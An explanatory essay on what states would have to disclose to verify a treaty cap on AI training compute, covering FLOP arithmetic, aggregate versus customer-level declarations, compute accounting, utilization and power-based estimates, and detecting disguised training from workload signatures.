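# National compute totals or customer records: what states would have to disclose to verify a limit on AI training

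## What a limit on AI training would ask states to declare

A training run is the computation that turns a network of random numbers into a working AI model. The developer feeds the network text, images or other data in batches. After each batch, the chips adjust the network's numbers, called parameters or weights, to bring its next output slightly closer to the desired one. They repeat this for weeks or months. A training cap is a treaty limit on how much computing each run, or all of a country's runs together, may use.

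A state that signs a treaty limiting AI training has to give the other parties some reason to believe it is complying. It could publish an aggregate declaration, a single figure for the computing used by all large training on its territory, which names no customer or training run. Or it could hand over customer records, which show who rented computing, how much and when, and run records, which list each training run with its operator, chips, dates and size. More detailed disclosure lets the other parties check more, but it also reveals more about companies that have broken no rule. The parties have to decide how much detail to require, and whether cryptography can provide some of the assurance without the disclosure.

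### Counting a run

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication in the number format that chips use for this kind of work. Anyone who knows the hardware can count a run like this:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

The peak is the manufacturer's speed rating for one chip. Utilization is the share of that peak the workload achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and an outsider has to estimate it from measurements or models of the workload. The other two terms are simple counts.

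As an illustration, take a fictional state with three cloud providers and 100,000 AI chips between them, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second. The chips run at 40% utilization for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The treaty caps each run at 10^26 FLOP, so in a quarter the state's chips can do about three cap-sized runs, or one run at three times the legal limit. All 100,000 chips together would reach the cap in 29 days. Over the full 90 days, some 32,000 chips are enough, a little under a third of the fleet. If the three providers were of equal size, each could therefore slightly exceed the cap alone, at 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. At 35% utilization, the same chips running for the same time would do 0.91 × 10^26 FLOP, which is legal. Whether a run breaks the limit can therefore depend on utilization, the only term in the formula that can't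 be read off a label or a calendar.

Inspectors can also calculate training compute from the model itself. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so a model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The two counts should roughly agree, which is useful to an inspector, but the model-based count requires the model's size and the amount of training data, both of which developers guard.

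### Why computing

A limit on AI training would measure computing as a proxy for what the resulting models can do, such as help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or escape human control. Computing serves this purpose because more of it has tended to produce more capable models and because it is hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, compares computing with other things a treaty might track. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms are hard to track because they take up hardly any space. Frontier training, meaning training near the current edge of capability, takes thousands of specialized chips and costs on the order of billions of dollars, so inspectors can monitor it without intruding on everyone who owns a computer.

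That last advantage depends on where the threshold sits. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to computation on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for multiple months. They add that a practical regime might start at hundreds of thousands of chips, a scale that frontier developers were already nearing in early 2025. The fictional fleet is modest by that standard. They acknowledge a drawback, since a frontier model may not have to run at large scale to be dangerous.

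Compute is also a loose proxy for harmful capabilities, so a cap on training FLOP may not achieve the goal of preventing them, as the same paper points out. It recommends conservative thresholds with periodic review where regulators cannot target precisely. Chips also get faster and more plentiful and algorithms get more efficient, so a fixed cap permits more capability each year. Baker and colleagues think that holding back a given capability indefinitely is probably not viable, and that states can at best use verification to monitor the frontier while others prepare defenses. If states needed more time, they could also restrict chip manufacturing, though that would have drawbacks.

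These are objections to the cap as policy, and they would apply even if it were perfectly verified. For verification, a FLOP limit has considerable advantages. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals can become concrete claims that another party can check, and a numerical limit on FLOP is about as concrete as a rule on AI can be.

As of December 2026 no binding cap is in force, and existing arrangements are some way from one. In September executives of the American companies Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary, one-page White House accord. It has no legal force, and none of the four layers of controls and audits it calls for is a limit on computing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies met officials on December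 3 and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover pre-release model testing and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen in November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this, and TechRadar's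 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In Shenzhen Trump also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### Who holds the numbers

If a cap came into force, private companies would be the first to hold the evidence needed to verify it. To bill customers who rent its chips, a cloud provider records the account, the type and number of chips, the data center, and the start and end of the rental. The usual billing unit is the chip-hour, one AI chip in use for one hour. In the fictional state, a chip-hour at 40% utilization is worth 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, and the cap corresponds to about 69 million chip-hours. An ordinary bill doesn't show what the customer did with the chips. A company that rents 35,000 chips for a quarter could be training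 a model, answering users' queries with a finished one, or simulating the weather.

A developer with its own cluster has an allocation record instead of a bill. This is the log of the software that assigns chips to jobs, and it lists the team or project, the chips and the times. Because the developer also knows what each job was and can work out its total FLOP, it is the best-informed party and has the most to lose from disclosure.

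The host government usually has the least first-hand knowledge. It may hold permits, tax filings or import papers for data centers, but these contain little information about how the data centers are used. It can, however, legally order the companies on its territory to report. Baker and colleagues would also use such reporting duties to assign blame, because a provider or host government is better placed than a foreign inspector to notice a violation early. Suspicion would fall on the party it reports, or on the provider or government itself if it fails to report a violation.

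Renting complicates this, because the chips and their user can be in different countries. The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap on November 16, 2026, when it tightened its chip restrictions on China to cover overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A training cap would have the same gap if some states that host large clusters stayed outside the treaty, since a member could exceed the cap by training there.

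### Ownership, use and four checks

Baker and colleagues call the two parties the prover and the verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. The prover must show that it complies, and may be a company or a whole government. The verifier checks this, and may be another government or a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance by many states as a third party.

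In Baker and colleagues' framework, provers make two kinds of declaration. An ownership declaration lists a prover's large clusters and could take the form of a registry of individual chips. A use declaration covers what those clusters did and contains model weights, training data, usage data, code, and technical information such as intermediate results and hardware utilization. Use declarations are much more sensitive because they contain an AI company's core intellectual property, so Baker and colleagues want provers to submit them only through technology that lets a verifier run tests without seeing the contents.

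A training cap probably needs less than that. That list is meant to support rules on nearly anything about a model, its data or its code, whereas a cap concerns only the total FLOP of each run. The declaration itself would need only the operator, chips, dates and total FLOP. A verifier who wants proof that the total is right would need the rest of the list too.

The framework then breaks verification into four checks. The violations below are illustrations from the fictional state.

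1. The declared uses are accurate, meaning that the prover really did the work it declared. A provider fails this check if it reports 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that came to 1.5 × 10^26, or if it passes the run off as customer queries.
2. The declared uses are compliant. A provider that honestly reports a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP passes the first check and fails this one. Under a cap, the check is a comparison of two numbers. Under a ban on certain biological training data, say, the verifier would have to examine the data.
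3. Known clusters have no undeclared large uses. A provider lists all its chips and then omits a 90-day run on 35,000 of them, which comes to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.
4. There are no hidden clusters. Some 40,000 chips that appear in no ownership declaration, either in an unlisted part of a known data center or at a site of their own, perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in the same period.

If all four claims are true, it follows that no large run has broken the cap. In practice, a verifier will be less than certain of each claim, and so of the conclusion.

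Baker and colleagues summarize the aim as declarations that are correct and complete, a distinction that matters at every level of disclosure. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, which the first check tests. It is complete if the prover left out nothing it had to declare, which takes the third and fourth checks to test. The second check tests neither property, since a correct and complete declaration can still reveal a violation.

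Completeness is harder to verify than correctness. A verifier can test whether an entry is correct by looking for evidence against it, but an omitted run has no entry to test. The verifier therefore needs an independent figure that the declared uses should add up to. The ownership declaration provides one, because 100,000 chips can do only a limited amount of computing in 90 days. If the declared uses account for all of it, none is left for a secret run. Checking that declared uses add up to the computing a data center performed is called compute accounting. It works only if the list of chips is complete, which is why the fourth check is needed.

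To verify a cap on training, the accuracy check has to extend to declared uses other than training, because a run above 10^26 FLOP may have been declared as something else. Baker and colleagues allow shortcuts for narrower claims, such as a claim that a prover used its computing in a particular way, but the claim that nobody exceeded the cap is too broad for those shortcuts. Their framework provides for checking other uses, with separate branches for training, for inference (running a finished model) and for work unrelated to AI.

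The checks also have to be about equally good. A prover that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to be caught, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of the weakest check. Suppose the first three checks each catch a violation 95% of the time and the search for hidden clusters succeeds 30% of the time (invented figures). The regime as a whole would then catch about 30% of violations, and spending money on better customer records would not raise that figure.

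Baker and colleagues note an exception to this rule of thumb, since a prover can commit several small violations that add up. Suppose the fictional state does 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP of a run in unreported time on a known cluster and another 0.6 × 10^26 on a hidden one. Together they break the cap, but a verifier who looks only for cap-sized omissions would miss both. The paper's remedy is a buffer, for example halving the threshold for each check. If two parts sum to more than 10^26 FLOP, at least one of them exceeds half of that. With three places to hide a run (a false entry, a known cluster and a hidden one), the threshold has to drop to a third. In the fictional state, the verifier would then have to search for hidden clusters of about 11,000 chips rather than 32,000, and for unreported uses of the same size.

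## What a national total can prove

What a national total can prove depends on what the treaty limits. If the treaty caps a country's total compute, the total is the regulated quantity, and customers' names add nothing to the state's claim, though they may help a verifier who doubts it. If the treaty caps each training run, the total is enough to determine compliance only in some cases.

The Washington naval treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set both a total and an individual limit on United States aircraft carriers. They could total 135,000 tons, with no carrier over 27,000 tons except for two of up to 33,000. Five carriers of 27,000 tons would have met both limits. Four carriers of 33,750 tons would also have totaled 135,000 tons, but each would have broken the treaty, and someone who knew only the total could not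 have told the two fleets apart.

AI proposals that give a figure tend to limit individual training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four prohibit training above a stated amount of computing: 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in two. The lowest limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The treaty drafted in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban the development of AI systems above a threshold, so despite its title it limits each system and not the world's total.

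Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, comes closest to describing a total cap, with a limit on the operations that a researcher or developer may use in a given period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. A treaty could give a whole state a similar budget. Unlike a per-run cap, this would restrict the many small experiments through which researchers find better algorithms. The effect might be modest, though. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in the pretraining (the main first stage of training) of two openly released models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Even a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. A total cap also lets a state spend its entire budget on one very large run, so a treaty meant to restrict both small experiments and very large runs would need a per-run cap as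 well.

### What the sum implies about the largest run

Suppose the fictional state declares 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for the quarter and, for the moment, that all of it was training. That could be thirty-one runs of 10^25 FLOP, each a tenth of the per-run cap. It could also be one run at three times the cap. In general, if *n* runs sum to *S*, the largest run *M* lies in this range:

S/n ≤ M ≤ S

The largest run must be at least as large as the average and can't exceed the total. Either bound can show whether a state has kept to a per-run cap *C*. If the total, S, is no more than C, every run complies, however many there were. If the average over n runs, S/n, is greater than C, at least one run broke the cap. In the fictional state, a declaration of one, two or three runs would reveal a violation, because even three runs average 1.03 × 10^26. With four or more runs, the average falls below the cap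 and the figures are consistent with both compliance and violation. No count, however high, would prove that the state complied, because the total could include thirty tiny runs and one huge one.

A minimum run size lowers the ceiling on the largest run. If every counted run used at least *m* FLOP, the other n − 1 runs take up at least (n − 1)m of the total, so M ≤ S − (n − 1)m. With thirty-one runs of at least 10^24 FLOP each, the ceiling drops only from 3.1 to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. With at least 7 × 10^24 each, it drops to the cap itself, and the count does show that no run exceeded the cap, but few real sets of runs would be that even.

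American and Soviet negotiators dealt with the same problem in the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976). It capped any individual explosion at 150 kilotons but allowed group explosions, in which several charges go off no more than five seconds apart. A group totaling 150 kilotons or less can't contain an explosion above the limit, so the negotiators required a breakdown only for larger groups. For those, there had to be a way to identify each explosion and determine its yield, and the other side could set up seismic stations nearby to count the explosions. The treaty banned groups above 1.5 megatons. Because a declared total below the cap could be false, the negotiators also let the other side measure yields from a planned 50 kilotons up.

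If a country's training total is below a per-run cap, no single run can have exceeded the cap. The fictional state's total of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP is less than a third of 10^27, so, if true, it would prove compliance under the two most permissive proposals. But it is 310 times Scher and colleagues' limit. The fictional fleet is also small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. About 1.6% of that stock, or 320,000 chips, would reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at the speed and utilization of the fictional chips. A bare total is therefore most useful for states that have few chips or do little training, and those states probably worry the other parties least.

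Even a total below the cap can mislead if a run outlasts the reporting period. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, gives an extreme case in a companion piece, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP, so a state that reported quarterly would show about an eighth of the cap each time. MIRI considers a run of that length unprecedented and thinks that someone might detect it. To rule one out, a verifier would have to add up consecutive totals for as long as a run could plausibly last, and that sum is less likely to stay below the cap. A verifier would likewise have to add two states' totals together to rule out a run that does 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP in each country.

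### Adding detail step by step

The table shows one quarter's declaration in the fictional state, in units of 10^26 FLOP, with the per-run cap at 1. Each row adds to the rows above it, and the last column assumes the entries are true and complete.

| Detail added | Illustrative declaration | What it implies about the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| National total | 3.1 | At most 3.1 |
| Totals by site | About 0.52 at each of six sites | At most 0.52 if no run spans sites; otherwise still 3.1 |
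| Totals by use | Training 1.9, inference 1.0, other 0.2 | At most 1.9, even if runs span sites |
| Runs in each size band | Ten of 0.01 to 0.1; four of 0.1 to 0.5; one of 0.5 to 1; none larger | Between 0.5 and 1 |
| Size of the largest run | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Records under pseudonyms | Fifteen entries with code names, chips, dates and FLOP | 0.8, unless some entries belong to one run |
| Named customer and run records | The same entries with customers and operators | 0.8, and the verifier can see which entries share an owner |

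Totals by site would clear the fictional state if a run had to stay inside one data center, but that condition is doubtful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training may make even small clusters useful for large runs when a developer combines them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, that developers will be able to spread training over many data centers with little loss of efficiency. In that case, two of the six sites are enough to exceed the cap, at 1.04. Under a total cap, site totals are still useful, but only because a verifier can compare each one with the chips and electricity at that site.

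A total divided by use can prove more than a single sum. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on Scher and colleagues' proposal, describes a regime that bans training runs above a threshold but permits inference on existing systems, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Under such a regime, a state with popular AI services could have an enormous total and do hardly any training. In the table, training comes to 1.9, which leaves open whether any run exceeded the per-run cap. Had it been 0.9, the training figure alone would have shown that none did, and the state would not have had to disclose individual runs. The division matters even more under a cap on total training, because the treaty then limits the training figure itself, and a sum of all computing gives only an upper bound on it.

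These totals don't show whether a state has labeled its compute use correctly. A state that used 2.3 units of compute for training can report 0.4 of them as inference without changing the national total. Scher and colleagues propose that chip monitoring start by distinguishing inference on existing models from the training of new ones, and that inspectors initially have ongoing physical access to the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility of chips that run models well and train them badly, but finds that not all of today's inference chips are limited enough in their ability to train.

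Size bands come from the treaty's thresholds. *Article IV*, a draft treaty clause with the same limits as Scher and colleagues' proposal, places no requirements on runs below 10^22 FLOP, requires a report before any run between 10^22 and 10^24, and bans larger ones. A state could publish just the number of runs in each band. Similarly, the 1976 treaty on nuclear explosions required each side to tell the other by July 1 each year how many explosions above 35 kilotons it planned for the following year.

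A state that reports zero runs in the band above the cap is directly claiming that it kept to a per-run cap. The counts in the other bands make a false claim slightly harder, because those runs must be able to add up to the training total. In the table, the fifteen runs could add up to anything from 1.0 to 4.0, which is consistent with the total of 1.9. If the state had listed only one run in each of those bands, they could have added up to at most 1.6, leaving 0.3 of its training unexplained. But a state could still hide a run of 1.2 by reporting it as two runs of 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to the same amount.

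To show that it met a per-run cap, a state could declare only the size of its largest run, say 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, without publishing any total. That would be only an assertion, though a national total and a run count would provide a limited check. If training totaled 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP and no run exceeded 0.8 × 10^26, there must have been at least three runs, so a state that declared two would contradict itself. Inspecting the largest declared run could confirm its size but couldn't rule out a larger one that the state left out. For that, the verifier needs complete records or compute accounting. Cryptography can prove the maximum of a set of hidden records, but not that the set is complete.

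With records under pseudonyms, the verifier can calculate the count, sum and maximum itself. It can multiply each entry's chips by its hours and look for chips booked twice. It can also notice entries that probably belong together, such as two runs of 0.6 under one pseudonym, where the second starts the day after the first ends. Linking entries this way works only if every provider uses the same pseudonym for a customer. Otherwise, a developer that rents from two providers looks like two customers. Real names, traced to the beneficial owner (the person or organization that ultimately controls an account), solve this problem and give the verifier someone to question, but the records can still be false or incomplete.

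Splitting a training run into several entries doesn't change the national total, so under a total cap nobody has to decide where one run ends and the next begins. A per-run cap requires that decision, and *Article IV* already has to set a second limit, 10^23 FLOP, for post-training, the further training that developers give a model after pretraining.

### The case for declaring only totals

The argument for aggregate declarations has three premises:

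1. A total answers the question that the treaty asks.
2. Other parties can check it.
3. It spares private parties who have broken no rule.

If all three hold, a state has no reason to hand over anything more detailed. Whether they do depends on the kind of cap.

Under a total cap, the first premise is true by definition once the parties have agreed on what counts as training and over what period. Under a per-run cap, it fails as soon as the training total exceeds the cap, however accurate that total is. Defenders of aggregates could reply that the state should also disclose the size of its largest run, which still names nobody. That figure would show whether any run exceeded the cap, but it would make the second premise harder to satisfy, because the other parties would have to be able to check the maximum as well as the total.

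A verifier may struggle to check even the total. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that a verifier who can measure the energy reaching a data center could convert it into a reasonable approximation of the FLOP performed there, but they add that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on mechanisms, including chips that meter their own computing, that do not yet exist at the standard governance would need. This imprecision is a bigger problem for a cap on total compute. Suppose the cap is 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the state declares 3.1 × 10^26, and the verifier's estimate could be off by 10%. The true figure might be 3.4 × 10^26, which is over the cap, and the verifier couldn't tell. Baker and colleagues worry that verification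 methods based on sampling and approximation may, in general, struggle to distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

Hidden chips are also a bigger problem for a total cap than for a per-run cap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find facilities with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s or more, but detection gets much harder below that size. In the fictional state, 10,000 hidden chips would do 0.31 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter, far too little to break the per-run cap. But if the state has already used its whole budget, any hidden training breaks the total cap. When a state actively conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a facility at the upper end of that range could break either cap.

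The second premise is doubtful for a total and more doubtful for a largest run, which is harder to check because a power meter doesn't show how a data center divided its work into runs. A verifier would probably want to see the parts of a sum before believing it. The naval treaty of 1922 capped total tonnage, but it also listed individual ships for this purpose. As printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, it names the 18 capital ships (its largest class of warship) that the United States could keep at first, with the tonnage of each and a total of 500,650. Britain's list has 22 ships averaging about 26,400 tons. One of them, the *Hood*, was 41,200 tons, well above the 35,000 that the treaty allowed for new ships, and nobody could have learned that from the total and the number of ships.

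Publishing a list of training runs would expose private customers, unlike publishing a list of warships. The third premise is therefore the main attraction of totals. A published sum does not identify anyone, although outsiders can sometimes work out a company's share when only a few companies are large. But this protects mostly against disclosure abroad. To stay within a total cap, a government has to divide the budget among its companies. Barnett suggests allocating centralized cloud computing, or having chips count their operations and enforce a limit. Either way, someone in the country has to record how much each company used.

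Under a per-run cap, disclosing only a national total may not keep developers' records private for long. Once the training total exceeds the cap, it is consistent with every developer complying or with one breaking the cap. To find out which, a verifier will have to ask for records or inspections. Because the total doesn't indicate which developer to check first, the request may go to all of them.

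## Checking declared computing against chip capacity

A verifier that doubts a declared total can test it against the chips before asking any company for its records. Compute accounting does this by subtraction. The verifier estimates what the chips did, takes away what the declared uses explain, and asks whether the remainder could hold a forbidden run:

remainder = estimated computing − computing explained by declared uses

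If the chips' capacity minus their declared computing is below the cap, they cannot have been used for a secret run above it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the entries, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The report warns that this last step is not trivial, because most ways of identifying a workload leave some doubt.

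### Two kinds of utilization

Most of the doubt comes from utilization. Baker and colleagues say it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of workload, the hardware and how well engineers have matched the two. At their rated peak, the fictional state's 100,000 chips could do 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The same chips running for the same 90 days would do 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 1% utilization, which is less than a tenth of the per-run cap, and seven times the cap at 90%.

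Engineers also measure utilization in two ways. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, each once. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts everything the chips execute, including repeats. Repeats are typical in training because computing an intermediate result again can be faster than fetching it from memory. If recomputation adds a third to the fictional state's 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP of training, the chips execute 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Power readings reflect all of them, while an estimate from the model's size and training data gives 1.9 × 10^26. A treaty would have to state which figure its cap refers to. The examples below use model FLOP.

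### Counting chip-hours

Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips. The simplest measures only time. The verifier counts the chip-hours in which chips were active, for instance with electricity meters on the supply to each server, and uses cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect the meters. It then works out how many chip-hours the declared work should have needed:

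chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × MFU)

The fictional fleet was active for all 216 million chip-hours available in the quarter. At an MFU of 40%, the declared 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP would have taken practically all of those hours.

But the verifier doesn't know that the figure was 40%. If the state's engineers had reached 50% without disclosing it, they would have finished the declared work in four fifths of the time, or 173 million chip-hours, leaving 43 million for a secret run. A verifier who assumed 40% would have found nothing missing. The verifier therefore has to assume that the work ran about as efficiently as anyone could have run it.

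That figure is an estimate. Baker and colleagues suggest basing it on results from similar workloads and clusters, or on theoretical models of the workload, and expect significant error bars either way. The chip's peak speed may also need checking, since a chipmaker from the same country could collude with the state. The verifier could compare the chips with reference chips, or strip some down layer by layer and scan them.

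### How much an error can hide

The computing that an error in utilization leaves unexplained is

unexplained FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × error in utilization × seconds

For an error of 10 percentage points in the fictional state, this gives

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.10 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is just under one capped run. With a million chips, the same error leaves room for almost eight.

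| Chips in the fleet | Left unexplained by a 10-point error, in FLOP | In capped runs | Error that makes room for one capped run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 0.78 | 12.9 points |
| 300,000 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.3 | 4.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 7.8 | 1.3 points |

The error is a share of total computing, so it grows with the fleet while the cap stays at a fixed number of operations. A verifier whose methods don't improve will therefore be able to rule out less each year. If the fleet grows tenfold, the verifier would have to estimate utilization ten times as precisely to keep up, or the parties would have to raise the cap.

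Even the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because a cheat could extend a declared run instead of starting a new one. The largest declared run in the fictional state was 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If its developer kept training the model in unexplained time, it would reach the cap after another 0.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An error of only 2.6 points would hide that extra training.

Watching for longer doesn't necessarily help. Random errors partly cancel out over several quarters, but if a state consistently runs its chips better than the verifier believes, the errors add up. After a year, a 10-point error in the fictional state would come to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

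### Honest operators who run inefficiently

Assuming high utilization makes cheating harder to hide, but it can also make honest operators look like cheats. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest state achieves 40%, the state can't explain 43 million chip-hours, the same number the cheat in the earlier example had to spare. If the state achieves only 30%, it can't explain two fifths of its chip-hours.

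Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume the best utilization achievable in practice and help operators reach it. They acknowledge that this help amounts to technology transfer, which is politically awkward, but think payment could make it more acceptable. They also think it would give away only a limited amount, since training runs already commonly achieve a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of around 50% and none can exceed 100%.

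Such help wouldn't suit everyone. Some services deliberately give up throughput to answer users faster, and the verifier would need other evidence of that, perhaps from the users. The verifier may also not know how efficient work unrelated to AI, such as a weather simulation, should be. The operator could move such work to chips that aren't specialized for AI or, if the work isn't sensitive, show the verifier what it is.

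Some discrepancies will remain. For ambiguous findings in general, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then, if necessary, moving to focused investigations, more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of the cluster. An honest but inefficient operator could therefore have to disclose more than an efficient one.

### Estimating operations from power

Every operation costs some energy, so the energy that chips use in a quarter limits how many operations they can have executed. Baker and colleagues express the estimate as an integral over the period:

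operations executed = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

P(t) is the power draw in watts at time t. E(t) is the number of operations the chips get out of each joule at that moment, which the verifier would have to infer from measurements such as temperature, cooling and wear. It compares the result with

operations explained = declared model FLOP × (HFU ÷ MFU)

The ratio at the end allows for recomputation. The most cautious verifier would set it at 1, which allows none, but the fictional state's honest recomputation would then look like 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP of secret work. The parties could instead agree on a ratio and oblige operators to stay within it. The stricter the ratio, the less efficiently they can train. Running a finished model normally involves no recomputation, so the method fits inference better. For training, the method doesn't combine well with the chip-hour method, because a verifier can't consistently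 assume both that an operator trained as efficiently as possible and that it recomputed nothing.

E(t) is harder to determine because it depends on the kind of work the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues expect that a verifier's measurements might give only a set of possible operation counts, one if the chips were training a model and another if they were running a finished one. The operator would then have to show which they were doing. A few standard meters can measure the power used by a whole data center, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Measuring each chip avoids this subtraction but may require redesigned servers with thousands of sensors.

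Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power reading leaves possible. They assumed a perfect meter, and also that the declared work really ran. On an Nvidia A100 chip, they found that a single operation could cost anywhere from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The number format made most of the difference, since 8-bit arithmetic is much cheaper than 32-bit. Their upper bound on hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity, is the smaller of an energy limit and a capacity limit:

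energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work occupies. That work may have used as much energy as r_high per operation or as little as r_low, and the difference could have powered hidden operations at r_hidden each. The term b covers uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The capacity limit is the capacity that the declared work left free, multiplied by γ because hidden work may use a faster number format. More declared work increases the energy that could have gone to hidden operations but leaves less capacity to run them, so the most hidden work is possible where the two limits are equal.

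If the verifier can confirm the declared number format, r_high is 2.19 picojoules, r_low is 1.10 and r_hidden is 0.51. The limits then meet at h = 0.42 and the bound is 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work greater than everything the chip could have done in the declared format. This bound assumes that every unknown favors the cheat at once, which may be physically impossible. In test runs, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity without raising the total energy above what honest work could have used.

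If the verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the chips' clock speed, the bound on hidden work falls to about 0.34 of capacity. Without the clock speed it stays near 1, and no method of establishing that speed is ready to deploy. Restricting the hidden work to the kinds of AI computation the study measured, and making a realistic assumption about idle power, brings the bound down to 0.059. The study doesn't extend the result from one chip to a data center. If the result did carry over to the fictional fleet, 0.059 of capacity would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little under half a capped run, and a million chips could hide more than four capped runs.

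### Recognizing a workload by its signature

A third method uses patterns in chip activity. Each workload produces a characteristic pattern in a chip's power draw or data traffic, called its physical signature. The verifier counts chip-hours as before, but accepts as explained only those that show the signature of a declared and verified workload. This calculation doesn't require a utilization figure. To learn what signature to expect, the verifier could run the declared workload on similar chips of its own, or the operator could derive the signature from a model of the workload. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a cheat could fit a workload into fewer chip-hours without changing its signature, which would free the saved time for other work.

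*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) concluded that a verifier would probably have difficulty classifying a determined state's workloads from power consumption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cited a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and chip-use data, but only when operators cooperated. It reported no known published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power as of April 2026. Researchers have since begun to publish such figures.

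Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training is a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights. The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. A classifier that had learned from the other disguises caught at least 99% of cases for three of them and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule for detecting the dip raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

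Sensors inside the chip produce similar results. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report. Of their 93 training workloads, 59 were disguised. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the method averaged 98.2% accuracy across twenty kinds of disguise but only 42.6% on the hardest. The greater weakness is that the operator's own software passes on the readings, so an operator could forge them or replay old ones.

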